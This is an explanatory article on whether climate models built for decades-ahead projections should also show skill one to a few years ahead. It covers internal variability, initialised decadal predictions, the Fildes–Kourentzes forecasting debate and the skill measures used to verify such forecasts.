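# Should climate models that project decades ahead also predict the next few years?

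## What do climate models predict, and why does one year differ from the next?

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land surface and ice. Governments and researchers use these models mainly to estimate how much the world will warm over the coming decades, and how much that depends on future greenhouse gas emissions. The same models, run differently, also produce forecasts for the next season and the next few years. Some forecasting specialists think a model that can project decades ahead should also be able to predict the next few years. Many climate scientists disagree, because a thirty-year warming trend and a single warm or cool year have largely different causes.

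### What a model computes

The program divides the globe into a three-dimensional grid of boxes, typically 100 to 300 km across in a global model (Mitchell and Scaife, 2018, *Climate Modelling*, a Royal Meteorological Society briefing paper). Each box has a temperature, pressure, wind and other quantities. Equations for the motion of fluids and the flow of energy give the change in each quantity over a short time step, usually between a few minutes and half an hour. Neighbouring boxes exchange heat, air and water, and the computer solves the equations again. At half an hour a step, a simulated century takes about 1.75 million steps. Clouds and other things smaller than a box are too small for the equations to represent directly, so modellers use empirical formulas for them. This is one reason why different models give different amounts of warming.

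A model run needs a starting state and forcing, which is an outside influence on the climate's energy balance, such as greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine particles in the air, many of which reflect sunlight), volcanic eruptions or changes in the sun. The model does not calculate how much coal people will burn or when a volcano will erupt. For the past, modellers use the historical record. According to NOAA's *Climate Models* (2025), a primer from the US ocean and atmosphere agency, they usually start the run from the conditions of an early year, often 1850, and supply the actual solar intensity, volcanic activity and greenhouse gas levels as it proceeds.

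No such record exists for the future, so modellers assume a scenario, a consistent account of how energy systems and land use might develop and what emissions would follow. Scenarios are not forecasts, as Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* points out about the newest set, which was written for a coordinated round of model experiments called CMIP7. The highest scenario in that set has lower emissions than its predecessor, but warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a note from the IAMC, a consortium of emissions modellers. A projection is a model's account of future climate under an assumed course of forcing. Because it depends on that assumption, it has not failed if emissions take another course.

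The model produces simulated weather for every box and every time step, from which researchers calculate rainfall, sea ice, global average temperature and much else. Climate is the statistics of that weather. The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives thirty years as the classical averaging period and credits the convention to the World Meteorological Organization (IPCC, *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, 2021). Because a single run simulates weather, it contains hot years and cool years, as the real record does.

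### Forced response and internal variability

Global temperature changes through the forced response and internal variability, both in such a run and in the real world. The forced response is the part of a change in climate that forcing causes, and since the 1970s it has been mostly warming. Internal variability is the fluctuations that the climate system produces without any change in forcing, as the ocean and atmosphere exchange heat.

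The largest of these year-to-year fluctuations arises in the tropical Pacific. Global temperature rises temporarily during its warm phase, El Niño, when the ocean releases heat into the atmosphere, and dips during its cool phase, La Niña. The last two complete years show the size of the effect. For 2025, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reported a global average 1.44 °C above that of 1850–1900, the usual stand-in for pre-industrial conditions. *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (WMO, 2026) gives a figure of about 1.55 °C for 2024. The world therefore cooled by roughly 0.11 °C in a year while greenhouse gas concentrations kept rising.

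2025 was cooler than 2024 in all eight datasets behind the figure, although the drop is smaller than the stated margin of error for 2025, 0.13 °C either way. The datasets differ mainly in the early part of the record, and those differences move all recent years up or down together.

*State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026), a January review for the website Carbon Brief, used the historical relationship between the Pacific and global temperature to estimate that El Niño added about 0.12 °C to 2024 and La Niña took about 0.05 °C off 2025. The resulting difference of 0.17 °C is larger than the observed drop between the two years. Without either event, 2025 would probably have been the warmest year on record. These statistical estimates assume that the two events affected global temperature in the same way as earlier ones did, but there is little doubt that El Niño warmed 2024 and La Niña cooled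 2025.

The end of a weak La Niña still cooled the first half of 2026, and every month from January to June was cooler than the same month of 2024. Then a very strong El Niño developed. WMO's *State of the climate in 2026* (2026) puts the average for January to September at about 1.47 °C. In the November edition of Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* review, Hausfather (2026) expects about 1.52 °C for the full year and about 1.7 °C for 2027, since El Niño's effect on global temperature is delayed. The forced response could explain very little of that 0.18 °C rise in one year. Hausfather's January review puts the long-term trend at about 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s and the recent rate at about 0.27 °C per decade, which is less than 0.03 °C a year.

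Forced changes are distinguished from internal variability by their cause, and only roughly by their speed, because forcing can also change abruptly. A large volcanic eruption, for example, cools the globe for a year or more, and that cooling is part of the forced response.

### How often a warming world has a cooler year

A made-up temperature series illustrates the relative sizes of the forced response and internal variability. In this series, the forced response is a steady rise of 0.02 °C per year. Internal variability is noise added to each year's temperature, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 °C.

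The change from one year to the next is then 0.02 °C plus the difference between two draws of noise. The variances of independent draws add, so the standard deviation of that difference is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141 °C. Temperature falls whenever the difference is below −0.02 °C, that is, more than 0.141 standard deviations below its mean:

P(next year is cooler) = Φ(−0.02 / 0.141) = Φ(−0.141) ≈ 0.44

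Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With no trend, the chance that a year is cooler than the one before would be 50%. A trend of 2 °C per century lowers that chance only to 44%. A fall of at least 0.11 °C, like that from 2024 to 2025, occurs in about 18% of years.

The series is a simplification. It leaves out eruptions, the real trend has not been constant, and real internal variability persists somewhat from one year to the next, since an El Niño can span two calendar years. None of this changes the 44% much. A trend of 0.027 °C a year gives 42%, and so does a correlation of 0.5 between the noise in one year and the next. A more serious difference is that the noise in this series is random by construction, so nobody could predict it. In the real climate, an El Niño builds up over months in water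 that instruments can measure, so some of the "noise" is predictable for a time.

### Why the average of many runs is smooth

Modellers usually make an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in their starting state, their model or both. They vary the starting state because the climate system is chaotic. A very small initial change grows until the sequence of weather, and eventually of El Niño and La Niña events, is quite different, though the statistics of the climate can remain predictable. If a hundred runs of one model have the same forcing but slightly different starting states, then in any simulated year some will be in an El Niño, some in a La Niña and some in neither.

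Averaging the hundred runs nearly cancels these fluctuations but keeps the response to the forcing, which all the runs share. In the illustrative series, the noise in a hundred-run average has a standard deviation of 0.1/√100, or 0.01 °C. That average falls from one year to the next in only about 8% of years, and a thousand-run average practically never falls, but each individual run still cools in 44% of years. A dip that occurs in every run at the same time, such as the response to a prescribed volcanic eruption, remains in the average.

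*What the IPCC models really say* (Schmidt, 2008) examined 55 model runs at a time when bloggers were arguing over whether a few years without warming contradicted the IPCC's models. The runs' mean trend from 2000 to 2007 was about 0.2 °C per decade, but individual trends ranged from a cooling of 0.23 °C per decade to a warming of 0.61 °C, and nine runs cooled. Some of that spread reflects differences between models, but four runs of a single model covered almost the entire range, from −0.21 to 0.61 °C per decade. Those four runs used the same equations, so internal variability is the obvious explanation for their spread.

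A later experiment removes the differences between models. IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 01*, the opening chapter of the panel's 2021 assessment, uses a hundred runs of one German model with identical forcing. From 2011 to 2021, global surface temperature rises in some runs and falls in others. Ocean heat content rises at nearly the same rate in all of them, so the simulated planet keeps gaining heat even when its surface cools.

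The smooth line on a chart of projections is usually such an average. It estimates the forced response, and Schmidt points out that the real world could not follow it, because the real world is a single run with its own El Niños. The spread of the runs around the line shows what a projection implies for individual years. It includes many cooler years, so the line is not a forecast that every year will be warmer than the last.

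### Projections, initialised predictions and seasonal forecasts

Much of the argument over short-term accuracy goes wrong because people test one kind of model output and draw conclusions about another. The IPCC distinguishes climate projections from climate predictions, though people often use the words interchangeably. A projection depends on a scenario of forcing, while a prediction starts from a particular state of the climate system and tries to estimate what will actually happen.

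Projections over decades normally come from free-running simulations, which do not start from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere. A run that began in 1850 contains no measurement of today's Pacific. Its only information about the present is the forcing, so its El Niños don't match the timing of real ones except by chance. Modellers intend such a run to reproduce the forced response and the typical size and character of internal variability, but not its timing. In 2024, observed temperature was slightly above the average of the 37 models that Hausfather used for comparison. In 2025 it dropped almost exactly to that average, which had no corresponding drop and should not have had one.

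To make an initialised prediction, modellers set the model's ocean and atmosphere close to their measured state and run it forward, usually for one to ten years, also assuming a course of forcing. Such a run should capture the forced response and some of the internal variability already under way. The starting state becomes less informative as the run continues, and the IPCC describes internal fluctuations like El Niño as unpredictable more than a few years ahead. Every year the UK's Met Office combines such runs for the WMO, and the May 2026 edition draws on 13 institutes. It gives a range of 1.3 to 1.9 °C for annual temperatures between 2026 and 2030, and an 86% chance that at least one of those years will be warmer than 2024. It also predicts a tendency towards El Niño conditions, particularly in 2027 and 2028, which a free-running simulation could not predict for particular years.

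The same model may be used in both cases. *NorPCM runs for DCPP CMIP7* (2024), a plan for experiments with a Norwegian prediction system, includes ten free runs from 1980 to 2039. It also schedules runs of five and a half years that start from an estimate of the actual climate, with ten runs for each of 23 starting dates, one every second year from 1980 to 2024. Since the physics is identical, any difference in accuracy between the two sets would show what the starting state adds.

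A seasonal forecast likewise starts from observations but covers only the coming months. Greenhouse gases hardly change in that time, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the present state of the ocean and atmosphere. The forecast predicts whether the next season will be warmer or wetter than usual and whether an El Niño will grow or fade. According to Hausfather, nearly all the forecast runs in early November 2026 showed the current El Niño becoming the strongest on record, with a winter peak of about 4 °C in the part of the Pacific that forecasters use as an index. Even an excellent seasonal forecast may contain no information about the climate of 2056.

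### The question in dispute

Researchers judge these products partly by hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods made, as far as possible, with only the information available at the start. (NOAA's primer uses the word more loosely, for free runs from 1850 that receive the actual forcing of later years.) A benchmark forecast is a simple forecast, such as "no change" or a straight trend line, that a model is expected to beat. Skill is accuracy relative to a stated benchmark forecast, and there are several formulas for calculating it. Probability forecasts should also be reliable, meaning that events given a probability of, say, 30% happen about 30% of the time.

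In 2011 two forecasting researchers, Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes, applied this kind of testing to a climate model and concluded that over a decade it did no better than simple statistical benchmarks. The climate scientist Noel Keenlyside, in *Commentary on "Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change"* (2011), welcomed the effort but doubted that the result was robust. Keenlyside also questioned the assumption that accuracy over the next decade carries over to the next century. It need not, because the forced response is predictable from forcing, while internal variability is predictable from the starting state. Keenlyside still thought short forecasts would probably help to improve long ones, because the climate system is non-linear and processes on different timescales affect one another.

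The short-term test is the demand that a model used for projections over decades also show skill one to a few years ahead. People disagree about whether a model's result on this test, good or bad, is evidence about the accuracy of its projected forced response over thirty years, and if so, how strong.

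## Why would anyone expect a thirty-year model to predict the next few years?

The demand comes mainly from people who study forecasting itself, often in business schools, by comparing methods on data that the methods have not seen. Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, give perhaps the fullest statement of the reasoning. Reduced to its steps, it goes like this:

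1. A forecasting method deserves trust only if it has a record of good forecasts.
2. Nobody can gather a record of thirty-year forecasts in time to act on it.
3. The equations that produce a thirty-year projection also produce the next few years.
4. So if a model forecasts the next few years badly, people should trust its thirty-year projection less.

Fildes and Kourentzes insist on a forecasting record because large models of energy use and national economies have forecast poorly, although they were detailed and realistic. They want a method to have worked before in circumstances similar to those it will be used in, and to have beaten a simple alternative. They think sound physics counts in a model's favour but can't replace a record.

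Climate modellers can run their models over the past, but they have usually adjusted uncertain parameters knowing the historical record, and Fildes and Kourentzes accept the common judgement that a match with that record is only weak confirmation. Suckling and Smith (2013) argue in *An Evaluation of Decadal Probability Forecasts from State-of-the-Art Climate Models* that a good hindcast shows less than a good forecast, because the model's designers had already studied the same history, but that a bad hindcast can still be instructive.

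Most climate scientists reject the step about shared equations, because a single year and a thirty-year trend have largely different causes. Fildes and Kourentzes partly accept this. They write that a model accurate in the short term is not necessarily suitable for longer-term forecasting, or vice versa, so they made 10 to 20 years their main horizon. Yet in their conclusions they call it implausible that models with poor accuracy over a decade will do well over longer periods.

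The two statements are consistent only if a decade is long enough for the forced response to matter. It probably is, because ten years of forced warming at the recent pace exceeds the usual year-to-year variation. One or two years of forced warming does not, so the same defence fails for forecasts that short.

### Three versions of the demand

"Predict the next few years" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one of them may leave the others standing.

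Taken most literally, this expectation means that if the world cooled from 2024 to 2025, the free-running simulations should have cooled too. The hydrologist Demetris Koutsoyiannis and his colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2008 and 2010, comparing such simulations with measured temperature and rainfall at 8 places and later at 55. They found that the simulated years did not match the observed ones. Even a perfect model would fail this test. Huard (2011), in *A black eye for the Hydrological Sciences Journal*, replied that nobody claims such runs can reproduce the timing of year-to-year variability.

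Huard preferred another of the group's comparisons, which used thirty-year averages, because greenhouse gases should affect those. However, the group calculated a correlation for each run and then averaged the correlations. Averaging the runs first would have removed much of the internal variability. A 120-year record also contains only four separate thirty-year periods, and with four points a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 1.

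Fildes and Kourentzes repeated the local comparison for temperature at six of the original eight places, among them Athens, Khartoum and Manaus. The average of several models' free-running simulations had errors 3.7 times as large as a "no change" forecast one year ahead, and 2.7 times as large ten years ahead. The ratio is lower at ten years because only the "no change" forecast gets worse as it looks further ahead. A free-running simulation gives the same value for 1990 whether the competing forecast dates from 1989 or 1980. A grid box hundreds of kilometres wide may also be steadily warmer or cooler than a single weather station, which inflates both ratios unless someone removes the offset. Fildes and Kourentzes grant that these simulations are not forecasts in the way that initialised predictions are, but they object that people base arguments and policy proposals on them as if they were.

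The misunderstanding that Huard described persists. RealClimate (2023), a blog by climate scientists, recounts a dispute with an author who mistook the particular course of internal variability in the real world for the forced response that a model should reproduce.

It is fairer to expect initialised predictions to forecast the drop, and some modellers have claimed skill with them. According to RealClimate (2015), Smith and colleagues forecast in 2007 that internal variability would partly offset warming for a few years, and Keenlyside and colleagues forecast in 2008 that global temperature might not rise over the next decade.

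This version of the demand also appears in political argument. In *Climate forecasting*, written for Net Zero Watch, a British group critical of climate policy, David Whitehouse sees a gap between annual and decadal prediction. Whitehouse lists among the failings of climate models the "enormous error-bars" that the Met Office needs when it predicts the global temperature of just the next year. But a wide range is not in itself a failure, because an honest forecast has to allow for the internal variability that nobody can predict. It is better to ask whether the range is reliable and whether it is narrower than anyone could manage without a model.

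The most modest version of this demand, and the hardest to dismiss, is that the models should at least beat a simple benchmark forecast. Naik (2014), in *Time series forecasting for global temperature*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests as a rule for outsiders that a complicated model is not ready for forecasting if it cannot consistently beat simple ones, such as persistence or a straight line, though it may still offer insight. Naik, who admits to being new to climate science, adds that greenhouse warming and natural variation may both be large. The warming would then matter a great deal but be hard to detect through forecasts, so the evidence for it would have to come from elsewhere.

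Suckling and Smith, who work on the statistics of climate forecasts, want comparison with simple benchmarks to become routine. They compared decadal hindcasts from four models in the European ENSEMBLES project with a method they call dynamic climatology, which contains no physics. To forecast three years ahead, this method separately adds each three-year change in the observed record to the present temperature, giving a few dozen possible outcomes. For global temperature, both the models and dynamic climatology beat a forecast based on a fixed historical distribution, but dynamic climatology often beat the models. In a conference abstract, they report no significant gain from the models at any lead time up to a decade.

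They still expect physical models to make better predictions eventually, because a method that only rearranges past observations cannot predict conditions absent from those observations. But they add that this expectation is not evidence about today's models. Even if only a physical model can extrapolate to a much warmer world, the existing ones may not do it well.

### "No change" against 0.03 °C a year

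Much depends on the benchmark and the years chosen. Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, argue that temperature varies irregularly on all relevant timescales, so the proper benchmark is "no change", which assumes that every future year will match the latest one. They applied it to the Hadley Centre's annual record for 1850 to 2007, which gave 10,750 forecasts up to a century ahead. The average error was 0.18 °C at twenty years and 0.24 °C at fifty. They considered these errors so small that even perfect forecasts would be unlikely to help policymakers.

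They then tested a steady warming of 0.03 °C a year, the rate in the IPCC's 1992 report, against the years 1851 to 1975. Its errors were 7.67 times as large as those of "no change".

The IPCC had projected nothing of the kind for that period. At 0.03 °C a year the world would have warmed by 3.75 °C between 1850 and 1975, and it actually warmed by a few tenths of a degree. The ratio rises from 1.45 for forecasts up to ten years ahead to 12.6 for those of 91 to 100 years, as one would expect from a rate that is far too fast for its period. It is even possible to work backwards from the last figure. Over about 95 years the rate adds some 2.9 °C. If the real warming over such a span was x, the projection misses by 2.9 − x and "no change" misses by x:

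(2.9 − x) / x = 12.6, so x ≈ 0.2 °C

The enormous ratio mostly restates the fact that the world warmed slowly before 1975.

Green and colleagues defend the choice of period as an analogy. They argue that industry was growing then too, greenhouse gases were rising exponentially, and scientists in 1850 might have projected the same warming from that. But warming depends roughly on the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so exponential growth in the concentration gives steady warming, at a pace that depends on the growth rate. According to Naik's essay, the concentration rose by only 15 parts per million between 1900 and 1940, the fastest stretch before about 1950, but by about 2 parts per million every year from 1990 to 2010. The later rise was roughly four times as fast on the logarithmic scale. Someone who accepted the IPCC's physics in full would therefore have projected much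 less than 0.03 °C a year for the nineteenth century.

The same paper gives a different result for the years after the IPCC's report. Green and colleagues started a forecast from every year between 1991 and 2007 and ran each as far as 2008. The IPCC's rate had errors 16% smaller than those of "no change", or 5% smaller against a satellite record. With 1991 as the only starting year, the rate did about as well as "no change" on the Hadley data, but its errors were 82% larger on the satellite data. Green and colleagues call this sample too small and its horizons too short to settle anything, which is fair, but it does at least test the rate on the period the rate referred to.

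Green, Soon and Armstrong acknowledge in a footnote to a later manuscript, *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change* (2013), that the IPCC never published the forecasts they had examined. They had derived those forecasts from the warming rate that the IPCC associated with exponential growth in carbon dioxide. Their own benchmark implied that every remaining year of this century would be within 0.5 °C of 2008. In current temperature datasets, 2024 was about 0.7 °C warmer than 2008.

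### A test of an actual climate model

Fildes and Kourentzes did not think "no change" was a strong benchmark for forecasts 10 or 20 years ahead, and they had forecasts from a climate model to test. They fitted a range of statistical methods to the Hadley Centre's global temperatures from 1850 onwards and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the starting point forward and refitted the methods, using starting years from 1938 to 2006.

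Simple exponential smoothing uses a weighted average of past temperatures as its forecast, with recent years counting most. Holt's method adds a continually updated trend, and a damped version makes that trend fade further into the future. Autoregression predicts each year from a combination of earlier ones. Fildes and Kourentzes also used two neural networks, which can fit curved relationships, one with only past temperatures as input and the other with carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels as well. Finally, they averaged all these forecasts with equal weights.

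Fildes and Kourentzes used DePreSys, an initialised version of the Hadley Centre's HadCM3 climate model and the system behind the 2007 forecast by Smith and colleagues. Its runs start from the observed atmosphere and ocean on four consecutive days and continue for ten years. Fildes and Kourentzes averaged the four runs. They knew of no other climate model with a comparable set of forecasts. The DePreSys set began only in 1982 and included 16 forecasts for ten years ahead and none for twenty.

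Mean absolute errors in °C, where smaller is better:

| Method | 1–4 years ahead, 1983–2005 | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 10 years ahead, 1948–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1978–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.116 | 0.202 | 0.152 | 0.273 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.156 | 0.290 |
| Holt's trend | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.184 | 0.306 |
| Damped trend | 0.098 | 0.195 | 0.158 | 0.287 |
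| Autoregression | 0.113 | 0.169 | 0.140 | 0.220 |
| Neural network, temperature only | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.175 |
| Neural network with CO₂ emissions | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.154 | 0.131 |
| Average of the above | 0.092 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.212 |
| DePreSys (climate model) | 0.067 | 0.127 | – | – |
| Number of forecasts | 20 | 16 | 60 | 30 |

At one to four years, the horizon of the short-term test, the climate model DePreSys has the smallest error, 42% below "no change". Fildes and Kourentzes say this result does not support the view that such models cannot capture short-term fluctuations. But another table in the paper, which expresses errors as a fraction of the "no change" error, lists 0.78 for DePreSys, where the figures above imply 0.58. An error of 0.78 would put Holt's method ahead. The two tables match for every other method, so one of the DePreSys figures is probably a mistake.

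At ten years DePreSys comes fourth, behind Holt's method and both neural networks, though it still comfortably beats a forecast of "no change". Whether that counts as failure depends on the benchmark, and choosing Holt's method as the benchmark takes hindsight. Holt's method ties for first place in 1992–2007, when temperature was rising steadily, but comes last over 1948–2007, and a forecaster in 1982 could not have known which kind of period was coming.

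Adding carbon dioxide emissions to the neural network makes its ten-year forecasts less accurate over 1948–2007 but its twenty-year forecasts clearly more accurate over 1978–2007. Fildes and Kourentzes take this as support for emissions as a cause of warming. The result also fits the idea that forcing becomes more useful for prediction as the horizon lengthens. The evidence is thin, however, because over 1958–2007 the networks with and without emissions are almost equally accurate at twenty years.

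Fildes and Kourentzes also asked whether a less accurate forecast might still contain information that a better one lacks. Forecasters call this an encompassing test. If forecast A encompasses forecast B, then anyone who has A gains nothing by adding B. To apply the test to DePreSys, they tried to explain its errors with each statistical forecast in turn:

observed temperature − DePreSys forecast = constant + a × statistical forecast + remaining error

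If *a* is reliably different from zero, the statistical method adds information that the climate model lacks. Only Holt's method met this condition, with *a* = 0.56 and a p-value of 0.014. Including it cut the standard error by 18%, from 0.103 to 0.084 °C. Fildes and Kourentzes concluded that DePreSys had not captured the recent trend adequately and that its forecasts reacted too strongly to conditions at the starting date.

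This is weaker evidence than it sounds. As they acknowledge, the 18% describes how well the equation fits the 16 cases used to estimate it. The figure might be lower for new cases. They also tried eight statistical forecasts. If the eight tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value as low as 0.014 about one time in nine.

From 2007, Holt's method forecast a rise of 0.30 °C over the first decade and 0.21 °C over the second, compared with about 0.18 °C a decade in the IPCC scenario that Fildes and Kourentzes used. Its success therefore doesn't suggest less warming ahead. A trend line does well in a warming world because it extends the warming, whatever the cause. A climate model can forecast less accurately than a trend line and still be right about the effect of greenhouse gases.

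Fildes and Kourentzes nevertheless called the primary emphasis on controlling carbon dioxide emissions misguided, partly because of the weaknesses they had found in the model. They also reasoned that averaging a climate model equally with Holt's method implies half the model's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. But the trend in Holt's method already includes any warming that carbon dioxide has caused, so halving the explicit carbon dioxide term in the formula is no evidence that the real climate responds half as strongly.

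Elsewhere they are more careful, acknowledging the small number of forecasts, the reliance on a single model and the danger of trying many methods until one succeeds. They say their results do not support people who reject global warming altogether. They also accept that forecast accuracy cannot be the main criterion for judging climate models, because the models have to work in conditions that nobody has yet observed.

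### Objections from both sides

The journal published the paper with two commentaries, one by Keenlyside and the other McSharry's *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (2011), and a closing two-page postscript by Fildes and Kourentzes.

Keenlyside's main statistical objection is that there were very few independent cases. The 16 ten-year forecasts cover only 25 years. A forecast from 1985 to 1995 shares nine of its ten years with one from 1986 to 1996, and no more than two of the forecasts can be chosen without any overlap. A single event can therefore affect several results. For example, the forecasts for 1992 and 1993 both fall in the cool period after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which DePreSys could not include in runs that started before it.

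Keenlyside also noticed that the ranking of the statistical methods, and the results of the encompassing tests among them, changed a lot with the period and the horizon. That may be a sign of overfitting, and it implies wide margins of error. So it was still unclear whether the statistical methods were significantly better than the climate model, or whether combining the two would help with new data. Keenlyside suggested testing averages over five or ten years, which contain less unpredictable noise than single years.

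Keenlyside also disagreed with Fildes and Kourentzes on principle, arguing that confidence in climate models comes from their ability to reproduce the climate change and variability observed so far. Fildes and Kourentzes regard that evidence as weak. Keenlyside added that some processes act mainly over the long run. For instance, feedbacks in the carbon cycle could speed up warming later in the century. A model might represent these feedbacks badly and still forecast the next decade well, so a poor long-term model can pass the short-term test, just as a good one can fail it.

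Green and colleagues made the opposite criticism, arguing in a 2013 manuscript that Fildes and Kourentzes had put too much faith in trends. With access to all 1,190 forecasts from each method, they found that the "no change" method had errors 2% smaller than the average of the six other statistical methods, and that beyond ten years the six were nearly 8% less accurate than "no change". They also report that the equally weighted combination of forecasts beat "no change" by 8% over the full one-to-twenty-year range.

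Using only the published error tables, Green and colleagues calculated that "no change" had a 5% advantage over the six methods. Holt's method accounts for all of that advantage, and the other five come out about 1% better than "no change". Their account of the climate models is also misleading. They write that even the least accurate of the six methods had less than half the error of the IPCC's forecasts, but that matches only the comparison at six weather stations, which used free-running simulations. In the table above, DePreSys predicted global temperature more accurately than all six methods at one to four years, and more accurately than three of them at ten.

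Green and colleagues, however, are closer to the climate modellers than to Fildes and Kourentzes on whether the long term can be inferred from the short term. They write that "short-term trends provide little information as to long-term trends," and they want tests on much longer records, including a reconstruction of the past 2,000 years. They disagree with the modellers about what to assume until such tests exist. Because they consider the causes of climate change too uncertain to include in a forecast, they assume "no change". Someone who accepts the physics of greenhouse gases will not consider this assumption neutral, because it amounts to a forecast that rising concentrations will have no net effect.

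Armstrong had nevertheless challenged the former US vice-president Al Gore in 2007 to a short-term bet on whether "no change" or warming of 0.03 °C a year would be the more accurate forecast for 2008 to 2017. The manuscript includes the caveat that over ten years random variation could easily produce enough warming for "no change" to lose. It also reports that "no change" had been closer in 40 of the first 60 months.

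## How is the skill of a one-to-ten-year forecast measured?

Fildes and Kourentzes had only 16 ten-year forecasts from a single model, too few to settle much. Climate modellers have since organised far larger sets of hindcasts. Boer, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *The Decadal Climate Prediction Project (DCPP) contribution to CMIP6*, set out the design of one such experiment, which many modelling groups agreed to run in the same way. (CMIP6 was the round of coordinated experiments before CMIP7.)

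### From start date to forecast

Modellers first choose the start dates. In the project's core experiment, a forecast starts late in every calendar year from 1960 onwards, so the first full forecast year is 1961. In the previous round, the standard was one start every five years.

For each start date, modellers must estimate the state of the ocean and atmosphere, including parts of the ocean that nobody measured at the time. The project lets each group choose its own data and method. Boer and colleagues reason that the differences between the groups' estimates reflect real uncertainty about the starting state.

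Modellers commonly put the estimate into the model in one of two ways. Full-field initialisation sets the model close to the observed values. Anomaly initialisation adds the observed departure from the real-world average to the model's own average. Suppose the tropical Pacific is 1 °C warmer than usual, and the model's Pacific is normally half a degree too cold. A full-field start puts the model at the real temperature, and an anomaly start puts it half a degree below. Boer and colleagues see no clear advantage in either method.

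The group then makes at least ten five-year runs from each date, with slightly different starting states. Sixty start dates therefore require at least 3,000 simulated years per model. Optionally extending the runs to ten years doubles the computation. All the runs use historical forcing until the record ends, then follow a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario.

### Removing the drift

Every model has its own average climate, a little too warm in some places and too cold in others. A forecast that starts from the real state of the ocean drifts towards that climate over months and years. The drift can be larger than the changes researchers hope to predict, so they estimate it from the hindcasts and subtract it.

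Boer and colleagues recommend doing this separately for each forecast range. To correct the third-year forecasts, for instance, researchers average all the third-year forecasts for the years 1970 to 2016, and average the observations for the same years. They then work with anomalies, which are departures from those averages:

forecast anomaly = forecast − average of all forecasts at that range

observed anomaly = observation − average of the observations

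If the third-year forecasts average 13.7 °C and the observations average 14.0 °C, a third-year forecast of 13.9 °C has an anomaly of +0.2 °C and counts as a forecast of 14.2 °C.

Forecasts for every range have to be averaged over the same calendar years. If a group averaged its first-year forecasts over 1961–2010 and its tenth-year forecasts over 1970–2019, the second average would include nine more years of warming. At 0.02 °C a year, that would leave a spurious difference of 0.18 °C in the corrected forecasts.

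Drift correction can also hide errors from the short-term test, because it removes any error that is the same for all start dates. A model might warm by 0.03 °C a year while the world warms by 0.02 °C. Three years after an accurate start, it would be 0.03 °C too warm, whether it started in 1970 or 2000. Researchers would subtract that error as drift, and the corrected forecasts could look excellent even though the model warms 50% too fast. The error would reappear only once the run no longer depended on its starting state and had returned to the model's own climate, which warms too much between 1970 and 2000.

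Boer and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting an average does not fix a wrong trend, and that researchers may need a correction that changes with the start date. Such a correction could well give users a better forecast, but it would also remove more of the error that reveals a model's wrong response to greenhouse gases.

### Correlation and squared error

The corrected hindcasts give a forecast value and an observed value for each start date and forecast range. Researchers usually average the ensemble members first, and often average over several years too, such as years 2 to 5.

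The anomaly correlation measures how closely the two sets of anomalies rise and fall together:

r = Σ(f × o) / √(Σf² × Σo²)

Here f is the forecast anomaly, o is the observed anomaly, and the sums run over all start dates. A value of 1 means the two are exactly proportional, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation does not depend on the size of the forecast anomalies, so doubling all of them leaves r unchanged.

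The mean squared error does depend on size. It is the average of (f − o)², and researchers turn it into a skill score by comparing it with the error of a benchmark forecast:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast / mean squared error of the benchmark)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as accurate as the benchmark has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. The scale is asymmetric, so a forecast with half the benchmark's squared error scores +0.5, but one with twice the benchmark's squared error scores −1.

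If the benchmark is simply the average of the observations over the whole period, the two measures are related:

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)²

where s_f and s_o are the standard deviations of the forecast and observed anomalies. The second term is a penalty for anomalies of the wrong size.

Both measures need many forecasts. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2022), in *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections*, point out that skill is a property of a forecasting system, so calling a single forecast skilful is not strictly meaningful. Correctly predicting or missing one drop in global temperature adds only one case to a system's record.

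### A straight line that scores 0.92

The illustrative series from the first section warms by 0.02 °C a year and has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. Take forty years of it, and use the forced response itself, a straight line, as the forecast. The variance of the line over forty years is

0.02² × (40² − 1)/12 ≈ 0.0533

and the noise adds 0.1² = 0.01, so the observations have a variance of 0.0633. The correlation between the line and the observations is

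r = √(0.0533 / 0.0633) ≈ 0.92

The high correlation overstates how good this forecast is. It arises only because both the line and the observations are higher at the end than at the beginning. The line never falls, so it misses every drop in temperature, and drops make up about 17 of the 39 year-to-year changes.

The skill score depends on the benchmark. Against the forty-year average, the line has a skill of 1 − 0.01/0.0633 = 0.84. Against the trend line, its skill is zero because the two forecasts are the same. A line twice as steep also has a correlation of 0.92, but its skill against the forty-year average is zero, because the amount subtracted for the wrong slope equals the amount added for the correlation.

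It helps to compare the trend line with two other forecasts. One is "no change", which repeats last year's temperature. The other is the trend line plus a prediction of internal variability that accounts for half the variance of the noise, and predicting that much would be a considerable achievement.

| Forecast for the next year | Correlation | Skill against the 40-year average | Skill against "no change" | Skill against the trend line |
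|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0 | −1.04 |
| Trend line | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Trend line plus half the noise variance | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

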